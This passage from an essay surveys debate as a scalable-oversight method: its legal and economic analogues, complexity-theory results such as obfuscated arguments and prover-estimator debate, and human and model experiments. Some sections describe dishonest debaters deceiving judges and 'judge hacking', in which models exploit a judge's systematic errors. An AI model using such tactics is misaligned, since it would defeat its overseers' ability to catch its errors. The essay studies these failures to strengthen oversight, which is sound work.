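Redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's lawyer asks further questions, undoes some of the damage. If it rescues 10 of the deserving plaintiffs and 3 of the undeserving ones, the judge makes 13 errors. In the model, cross-examination followed by redirect gets as much information as possible out of the plaintiff's testimony. But the plaintiff still has less reason to gather evidence than without any cross-examination, so overall accuracy could rise or fall. Questioning by the judge can serve the same purpose as redirect. In the dispute over sexual assault hearings at US colleges,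 one proposal was for the accused to submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose which to ask.

In a debate about a patch, the proposer's reply to the critic serves the same purpose as redirect examination in a trial. If the critic always speaks last, it can raise doubts that the proposer has no chance to answer, and it may have less reason to run its own tests.

### Letting advocates search in turn

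Opposed advocates may lose motivation if they learn each other's results before they finish. Suppose each advocate in the release example can search twice. If the first search fails, a second has only a 13% chance of success, because the evidence probably doesn't exist. If the critic has already found a fault, the proposer can at best get the release left alone. To keep the proposer searching, the maintainer must reward it for that outcome too.

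Under Beniers and colleagues' formulas, each advocate must earn 7.5 if the maintainer leaves the release alone and 15 if the maintainer makes the change it argues for. Each then receives 7.5 on average for searches that cost 1.6, which leaves a surplus of 5.9. If the advocates report only at the end, the surplus falls to 2.

Searching in turn also saves money, because the maintainer can set the second advocate's bonus after seeing what the first has found. If the proposer completes both its searches before the critic starts, the surplus is again 2 each, but the process takes twice as long. If there is time for only one search each, the surplus disappears, but each advocate finds only 80% of the existing evidence instead of 96%. Keeping reports sealed until the deadline would avoid the delay, as long as neither advocate can learn the other's results.

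For a yes-or-no decision, having the two sides search in turn can also avoid some searches. Beniers and colleagues point out that a decision maker who favours the status quo should first ask for the case for change. If a maintainer would reject a patch without proof of its benefit, the critic doesn't need to look for faults until the proposer has supplied that proof.

### What people did in laboratories

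Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested whether advocates investigate more thoroughly than neutral lawyers. They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in the case of a man who had stabbed a friend, possibly in self-defence. Half represented one party and believed their pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were to help the judge reach a fair decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay.

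The students had five chances to buy facts, each costing more points than the last, and believed that their remaining points would affect their pay. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. The experimenters controlled the share of facts favouring each side. The table averages over the two kinds of opponent the students faced.

| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Facts bought by advocates | Facts bought by neutral lawyers |
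|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Advocates bought significantly more facts only when most of the facts were against them. The other two differences were not statistically significant. The number of different facts that reached the judge also did not differ reliably between pairs of advocates and pairs of neutral lawyers.

The pairs differed mainly in the balance of facts they presented. When 25% of the available facts favoured one side, about 25% of the facts passed on by pairs of neutral lawyers favoured that side, compared with about 36% for pairs of advocates. Advocates for the weaker side searched harder, and advocates on both sides passed on almost nothing unfavourable to their own side. Lind and colleagues note that this shift corrects a false impression if the first facts found were misleading, but otherwise makes a strong case look weaker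 than it is.

The neutral students' pay did not depend on the verdict, so they had no reason to avoid conflicting evidence. The experiment therefore does not contradict Dewatripont and Tirole, but it suggests that investigators who want to be fair may not need an opponent to make them search. The experiment measured what the lawyers presented, not whether a judge then decided correctly.

*Information Gatekeepers* reports an experiment in which two adversaries could pay for public information to influence a decision maker. As predicted in theory, when information became more expensive for one adversary, that adversary bought less and its opponent bought more. About 15% of participants' choices were mistakes, with a higher error rate for buying too much information (39%) than for buying too little (8%), and participants learned little over 40 matches. Because all the information was public,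 neither adversary could hide an unfavourable result. The experiment did not compare the adversaries with a neutral investigator.

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used laboratory data to compare adversarial and inquisitorial procedures and test Shin's prediction that the two would treat cases differently when the decisive facts stayed hidden. According to Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, auditors in these experiments enforced a rule against perjury, and anyone who falsified or embellished evidence lost their entire potential payoff. The results therefore apply to parties who risk a severe penalty for lying.

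In an experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues, groups of three played 30 rounds. Two senders saw a number between −100 and 100, and a decision maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One sender always wanted the guess to be "positive" and the other "negative". Senders could misreport the number, but larger lies cost them more. In some groups both senders reported, and in others only one did.

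Decision makers were no better informed with two senders than with one, although two senders together spent about twice as much on lies. Senders who reported spent about the same on average in both versions, but their lies succeeded much less often when they had an opponent. In theory, decision makers could have learned the truth in either version, but they sometimes trusted reports too much and sometimes too little. The senders already knew the number, so competition could not improve decisions by making senders search harder.

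## What has been proved about debate between AI systems

Suppose a proposer adds up 1,024 invoices and reports the total, but has one of the amounts wrong. The judge can look up any invoice but doesn't have time to look up all of them. The critic has also added up the invoices and knows the total is wrong.

The judge asks the proposer for the total of the first 512 invoices and the total of the last 512. These must add up to the false grand total, so at least one is false, and the critic says which. The proposer then gives totals for the two quarters that make up that half, the critic picks a quarter whose total is false, and so on. After ten steps a single invoice is left. The judge looks it up and finds the proposer's amount is wrong, having done ten additions and one look-up.

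If the grand total is right, an honest proposer can give correct subtotals at every step, so the last invoice matches the proposer's amount whichever halves the critic picks. The honest side can therefore always win. In the cheap-talk models, a judge learned nothing from two advisers who only wanted to win. The advisers' motives are the same here, but the judge can check the last claim.

A lone checker who checks *k* of the 1,024 invoices at random finds the error with probability *k*/1,024, and so must check 973 invoices for a 95% chance. Doubling the number of invoices doubles the checker's work but adds only one step to the debate.

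### What a judge can decide with two advisers

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out how far this method extends. Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with *n*, the length of the question. The number of steps a polynomial-time judge takes grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². The class PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

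"AI Safety via Debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements leads to the right answer. The proof uses the known result that every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as asking whether there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, so that a quick final check succeeds. This is the same as asking whether the first player can force a win in a debate.

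For example, counting the prime numbers below 2³⁰⁰ one at a time would take longer than the age of the universe. In a debate, the proposer states the count for the whole range and for the lower half, and the critic picks the half with the false count. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after about 300 rounds the judge tests a single number. The same method can check a simulation with an exponential number of steps, as long as no step is random. The proposer states the result at the midpoint and at the end, and the critic chooses which half to dispute.

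Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because they don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what a debate can settle, provided the debaters are strong enough and play optimally.

### One adviser questioned at random

The class of problems a judge can decide depends on whom the judge hears and what the judge may ask.

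| What the judge hears | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|
| No adviser | P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| One adviser's proof, read once | NP, the problems whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable proofs |
| One adviser's proof and an opponent's single reply | Σ₂P, which contains NP |
| A debate whose length grows with the question | PSPACE |
| One adviser, questioned at random | PSPACE |

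The result in the last row, which Adi Shamir proved in 1992, seems to make the second adviser unnecessary. When a claim has mathematical structure, a judge can use random questions to catch errors. Suppose an adviser claims that a large table of numbers *C* is the product of two others, *A* and *B*. The judge can pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones and check whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, instead of redoing the whole multiplication. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the check catches the error at least half of the time. Ten independent checks therefore miss an error with probability at most 1/1,024, and nobody has to find the faulty entry. Zhang and colleagues use this test as an example of how a person could check a language model's answer.

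Invoices have no such structure, because no formula connects one invoice to the rest. Neither do human judgements, such as whether a contract clause is fair. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that Shamir's theorem fails when the computation has to consult an "oracle", a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. A person's judgement or the web can be such an oracle. The theorem of Irving and colleagues still holds with an oracle, so debate keeps an advantage for the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for.

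Better questioning of a single adviser cannot entirely remove this advantage. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol with a single adviser works for all computations that use an oracle. If a result, such as the invoice total, depends on every one of many unpredictable answers, a judge with a single adviser has to check them all.

Many results do not depend on every answer the oracle gives. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers would not change its result. Suppose a conclusion would survive errors in 5% of the answers behind it. If an adviser's false conclusion follows from the answers it reports, more than 5% of those answers must be false, and checking 60 of them at random will reveal at least one false answer with probability about 95%. The adviser could try to tailor its record of answers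 to the judge's questions, so in one version of the protocol it must first send a checksum, a short summary that ties it to one record. Chen and colleagues also show that a single adviser is enough if the oracle can be described by a simple enough polynomial.

They argue that tasks relying on human judgement should be robust anyway, since people make mistakes. If a task isn't robust, asking several people each question and taking the majority answer may make it so. They also object that debate needs two equally able models, and at least one must have an incentive to be truthful. An opponent is therefore most valuable when one wrong judgement can overturn the conclusion and the critic knows where to look.

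### Flaws that the critic cannot find

The theorem about PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose instead that the critic knows the invoice total is false because it doesn't match the bank balance, but doesn't know the true subtotals. It has to guess at each step which half is false. Its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1/1,024, the same as a lone checker's chance of finding the false invoice by looking up one. In almost every other case, the debate ends at a correct invoice and the proposer wins with a false total.

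A critic could add up 1,024 invoices, but in harder problems, checking a single part may take more computing power than either debater has. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one that both debaters know is flawed, though neither can feasibly find the flaw. The sketch treats such arguments as the main reason a debate might reach a different result than a full examination of the argument would.

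The judge can't solve this by believing a critic who says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any long, correct argument.

Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues came across the problem of obfuscation in debates between people, described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. One expert honestly defended the right answer, another defended a clearly worse one, and a judge had to choose. The researchers were looking for either a set of rules that worked or a dishonest strategy that reliably won. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation emerged unplanned in this work, which suggests that trained debaters might discover it too.

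### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoids the problem by having the debater write out the full argument in steps that a human could judge. The opponent points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. In the invoice example, the debater would list every amount and the running total after each. An opponent that goes through the list will find the false line.

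Debate of this kind is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. The formal game is constant-sum, and the debater arguing for the right answer has the higher expected reward even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

The main drawback is the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, for code, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the original form of debate, the two sides need to discuss only the parts they disagree about. The method also solves a narrower class of problems. A polynomial-time debater must be able to produce the complete argument, so the method does not help with a true claim whose full justification is too long to write down.

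### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, keeps the step-by-step search but changes who chooses the next step. A prover splits its claim into subclaims. The estimator assigns each one a probability of being true and does not have to find a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

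An obfuscated argument now works against the prover. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 subclaims is false and that neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 1,023/1,024 probability of being true, or about 99.9%. The prover's task is to show that one of these probabilities is clearly wrong, which would require better information about some subclaim than the estimator has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computing power than the prover.

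This protection can also defeat a correct argument. If all 1,024 subclaims are true, giving each a probability of 99.9% is nearly right, so the honest prover has no large error to point to. But the conclusion is true exactly when every subclaim is true, so a change of 0.1 percentage points in each probability can separate a true conclusion from a false one.

The theorem excludes such cases by requiring a stable argument, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities have only a small effect on the conclusion. An honest prover wins if it can find one stable way to split the claim into subclaims it can solve. The honest estimator's guarantee does not depend on stability. The protocol rejects a true claim that has only unstable arguments, because it can't distinguish those arguments from false ones. Like a conservative checker, it rejects some true claims in order to accept fewer false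 ones.

For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover would have to supply enough tests to make the patch convincing as a whole, even if the estimator doubts any single test. If the patch fails in a way that neither side can find, the estimator can assign low probabilities, and the prover cannot show that any of them is unreasonable.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the others, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error, and the current definition uses each subclaim's overall probability.

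The guarantee for the estimator has two further limits. It holds on average over a range of questions, so the prover may still win with a false answer on a few of them. The estimator's winning strategy also depends on the prover's, because the proof constructs it by fixing the prover's strategy and then repeatedly playing the prover against itself.

### Penalising fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes both limits for the same class of problems. The proposer again splits a claim into subclaims. The critic can either choose one to debate further or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proposer loses.

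In the paper's example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. The proposer names two thirds of the papers as doing so. If the assumption is unjustified, at most half do, so the proposer must have wrongly named at least one sixth of all the papers. A critic that picks one of the named papers at random therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one of these errors. If the proposer instead names 50 papers out of 99, one error could reverse the majority, and the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive.

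The paper measures sensitivity by a number ρ, called "fractional block sensitivity", which is 4 in the two-thirds example. In general, the critic can choose a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, so a debate through *d* levels of subclaims ends at a false one with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over five levels, a full search would cover about 9.5 billion of them. With ρ = 4, the critic has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim in each debate, so about 3,000 debates would be enough for a 95% chance of exposing it at least once.

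On every individual question, honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle can do substantially better. When the best way to split up a claim has sensitivity ρ at every level, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρ*ᵈ* queries.

In the invoice example, each split has two parts and both must be right, so ρ is 2, and ten splits give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The limit means that a critic who doesn't know the subtotals can't avoid a search of about that size. The ten-step debate worked because the critic had already added up the invoices.

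An honest critic in this protocol chooses at random, using probabilities it can calculate from the proposer's claims, so a judge with a random number generator could do the same. According to the paper, the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues, which makes a single adviser sufficient, implies a limit on ρ. For robust arguments, there is therefore little theoretical reason to prefer a pair unless the critic can do better than chance at finding the flaw.

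### How much of the debate the judge must read

If people judge debates, the time they need matters as much as the problems they can settle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure this time by the minimum number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must read from the question and the debate together, which they call the "debate query complexity".

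Their main theorem is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an added hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the question but not on its content. A judge who reads very little of a debate can therefore decide any problem that an efficient debate can settle.

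Suppose a computation consists of 2²⁰ (about a million) simple operations, each of which combines two bits into one. As before, the proposer writes down the result of every operation, and the critic names one that it says is wrong. The judge can settle the debate by reading 23 bits: 20 to identify the disputed operation, two for its inputs and one for its result. In general, for a computation with *s* operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

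In general, the judge can't read much less than this. Each bit has two possible values, so a judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, follows one of at most 2 to the power *ℓ* routes. Together, these routes contain fewer than 2 to the power *ℓ* different bits. If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit question, the judge must therefore read at least about log₂ *n* bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random does not help in the case of PSPACE.

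Debate reduces only the judge's work, and the proposer may still have to write out an enormous computation. The theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not address obfuscated arguments. It also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. When the outcome depends on 23 bits, misreading one of them can reverse it.

### Judges who make the same mistake every time

Zhang and colleagues observe that formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct. Random mistakes do little damage to such results, because the judge can answer the same question several times and take the majority answer. If a judge misreads any invoice 10% of the time, independently on each reading, the majority of three readings is wrong 2.8% of the time. Repetition does not correct systematic errors, such as always reading a refund as a charge. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the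 UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of such errors.

Debate can make these errors much more harmful. If a judge consistently misreads ten of the 1,024 invoices, or about 1%, a random check will rarely pick one of the ten. But a dishonest proposer can put its false amount on an invoice that the judge will misread in its favour. An honest critic follows the false subtotals to that invoice, the judge looks it up and sees nothing wrong, and the proposer wins. A dishonest critic can do the same to a correct total by choosing the halves that lead to an invoice the judge will misread. A judge that misreads only 1% of invoices can therefore misread the deciding invoice in every debate.

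Carro and colleagues report that *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) showed how a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, and researchers have already seen models learn to do it in training. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges are vulnerable too. In 196 trials where one debater used a biased argument, they sided with that debater 62% of the time.

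Letting the critic override a limited share of the judge's answers can protect a debate against the judge's errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The critic may replace the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only if it has an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

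If ε is 1%, the critic may overrule the judge on up to ten invoices. A proposer claiming that at least 900 of the 1,024 invoices are in order would still win if the true number were 1,000. A proposer claiming an exact total would lose even if it were right, because the critic could refute the claim by overruling the judge on one invoice. The veto therefore protects against false acceptance but causes more false rejections.

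The post acknowledges a problem with measuring ε. A judge may be wrong about 1% of everyday questions, but trained debaters might steer almost every debate towards strange questions within that 1%. A reader also objected that if the critic can choose which answers to replace after seeing the question, the answers that matter to it may be such a small share of all possible questions that it can replace every one. The reply to questions about how to set ε was that developers could raise it until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This finds a value the system can tolerate but doesn't establish how often judges are wrong.

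Voudouris and colleagues argue that a jury could help if its members have different weaknesses. If three judges each misread 1% of the invoices and their errors are independent, a dishonest adviser needs an invoice that at least two of them misread. Among 1,024 invoices, there would be 0.3 of these on average, compared with ten for a single judge, and about a 74% chance of none.

If the three judges are copies of one model, they misread the same ten invoices and the jury adds nothing. Even different models may share many errors. Three independent judges, each with 90% accuracy, would reach 97% as a jury, but in *SLMJury* (2026) the best jury of three small language models was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge. Carro and colleagues found that discussion among seven model judges improved accuracy only when the panel was diverse. The judges on their diverse panels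 differed in both model and persona, so either could explain the gain.

These tests measured average accuracy, whereas a dishonest debater looks for the worst case. If three judges each misread 1% of a million invoices, a majority would still misread about 300 of them even if the judges' errors were fully independent, and the debater needs to find only one.

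## Experiments with one adviser, two advisers or none

The theorems on debate assume skilled advisers and a judge who makes few systematic errors. Researchers have tested debates between people and between existing models, without training either for the task. In these experiments a judge answers questions with no adviser, one adviser or two, and the researchers compare how often the judge is right. The results depend heavily on what the judge can see and on how often a single adviser argues for the wrong answer.

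### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave each judge a hard two-choice question about a science-fiction story, but not the story itself. The advisers, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read the story and argued for the answers they were assigned. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

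Judges were right in 84% of debates and in 74% of sessions with a single assigned consultant. An opponent helped by quoting evidence that a dishonest consultant would have left out. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultant sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate lost its advantage, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right in 87% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of those where it argued for the right one.

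In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from model debaters on the same kind of question. Each debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
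| One assigned consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent. Judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, because no opponent corrected the dishonest ones.

Much of the benefit in these experiments came from giving judges pieces of a text they couldn't otherwise see. A model judge that read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading the whole story. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

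Kenton, Siegel and colleagues separated the effect of hidden text by testing nine tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic problems in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Where the text was hidden, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though reading the text helped more. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the results varied by judge:

- GPT-3.5 did significantly better with a debate than alone.
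- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate.
- Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater, did worse too.

Debate therefore outperformed an unaided judge largely because the judge couldn't see all the evidence. A maintainer who can read a whole patch is more like the judges who saw everything, while one who has time to read only a small part is more like those who relied on quotations.

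### Why assigned consultancy is easy to beat

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. But an assigned consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, while a debate always includes someone arguing for the right one.

Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline as a worst case, and they acknowledge that a real model may be right more than half the time.

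*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the consultant's accuracy matters. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o cited sources and argued either for both sides (debate) or for one assigned side (consultancy), with 448 sessions of each. The participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

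Across the published subgroups combined, judges were right in 83.9% of sessions when the consultant was right and in 37.4% when it was wrong. The table shows how accurate they would be if they reacted the same way to a more reliable consultant.

| Share of claims on which the consultant is right | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 61% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 84% | 76% |
| 90% | 79% |

A consultant that was right about 70% of the time would therefore match debate. This estimate is rough because judges would probably trust a more reliable consultant more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. A consultant that chose its own answers would also tend to be wrong on the harder claims.

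For a more direct comparison, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues took only the sessions in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, and compared them with debates in which one side defended that answer and the other had to oppose it. The model's own answers were right on 88% of the questions with hidden text, 84% of the other text-only questions and 71% of those with images.

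On tasks with hidden text, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after a debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy. However, the open consultant was about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, judges rejected many more of the model's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

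An opponent can therefore make a judge more cautious without making it more accurate. In an invented example, 84 of 100 patches are sound. After hearing only the coding agent, a maintainer merges 95% of the sound patches and 90% of the faulty ones. With a critic, the maintainer merges 85% of the sound patches and 50% of the faulty ones. The critic prevents about six bad merges but leads the maintainer to reject about eight more sound patches. Total errors rise, but the critic is still worth having if merging a faulty patch does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

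### Trying to improve on an open consultant

In both experiments in *Confirmation bias*, people knew that the model advising them was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The model's original answers were right on three of the four questions each person saw. After questioning the model, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its original answers.

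Half of them had first read arguments for both answers. The same model wrote both, so this wasn't a contest between opposed advisers. The arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they helped on questions the model had got wrong. This resembles the pattern in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' debates, except that here the researchers found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right.

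In the second experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions. They read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. A group that also received the model's suggestions about what to check was right 73% of the time. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

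An open consultant could be even harder to beat if it were trained to convince the judge of whichever answer it chose. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, had this kind of consultant in mind and argues that it needs the training to be a strong baseline. The consultants in these experiments had no such training.

### Judges who start with a wrong belief

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but 8.6% of debates. Their final accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher with debate. For sceptics, the advantage was about 5 points and not statistically significant.

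Carro and colleagues tested whether debate corrects false beliefs about little-known scientific and technological developments. They ran five experiments with 507 people in all. About half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned an assigned consultant, and then chose again.

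Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate group started 10 points lower, which may account for part of its gain, since a group that happens to start below 50% would tend to move towards 50% just by guessing again.

In another version, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. Their accuracy was 50.6% before reading the debate and 58.4% after. The latter was not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether the debates changed people's wider beliefs.

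Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped individual answers and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups that talked after reading a debate were no more accurate for having done so, scoring 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

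### Models as judges and juries

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to weaker models, with mixed results. The table covers models that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
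| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The larger models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so debate could add little. To study how debate affects prior beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to adopt a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but didn't significantly help the other three large models. The researchers told each model to keep to its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if it heard good reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

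Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judges were more accurate when given personas with the backgrounds and beliefs of the study's human participants. These judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, about the same as people.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, having three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 vote as judges gave no significant gain, and using seven judges instead of three made no significant difference. Requiring three judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges tended to adopt the majority's answer whether or not it was right.

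The effect of discussion depended on the panel's makeup. On panels of seven identical models, 16.5% of minority judges with the right answer abandoned it, while only 8.6% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. On panels of different models with different personas, 11.1% of minority judges with the right answer abandoned it and 27.8% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. Carro and colleagues did not test voting on diverse panels.

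### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied how judges that benefit from a critic differ from those that don't. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles, and showed the judge each task and the whole proposed answer. The proposer chose its answer, the critic could agree or disagree with it, and the baseline was open consultancy. The design therefore avoids hidden text and consultants who must argue for wrong answers.

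They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If two thirds of answers are right, a judge that approves everything is 67% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 40%.

The table shows how much adding a critic changed this score. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself, based on a review of transcripts where its verdict was right.

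| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

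The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

In the three successful pairings, the critic lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the false rejection rate stayed about the same. On a programming problem, for example, the critic could supply an input on which the program failed, and the judge could trace what happened. The opponents in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' debates also reduced false acceptances, but they increased false rejections, possibly because they had to attack right answers, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critic could endorse them.

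A critic needs to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that gap alone does not predict success. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic checked answers about as well as the judge did without help. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

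The judge also has to check the critic's objection instead of just noting that the critic disagrees. Suppose a critic reports that a patch fails on an empty list, and the judge rejects the patch without tracing the code on that input. The judge can still learn something from the objection if the critic is free to agree, because such a critic should object more often to faulty patches. But a critic rewarded only for rejections objects to every patch, so the judge can learn only by checking what it says.

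Five pairings are too few to establish these conditions firmly. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one fails. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the pattern.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak to follow them. That would fit Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' results, in which debate hurt both the weakest judge and the judge as strong as the debaters. But in Carro and colleagues' own experiment, debate helped people more than it helped most models, and people differ from models in more than ability.

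### Whether replies matter

Letting the two sides reply to each other did not help in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

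Advisers' chance to answer each other may matter more when they lie well. In a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge had decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other's claims. Most of the models in the later experiments had training that encouraged honesty, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

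If replies add nothing to a debate, a single independent review takes less work and may do as well. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't provide the same benefit, so the critic's benefit didn't come only from using more computing power.

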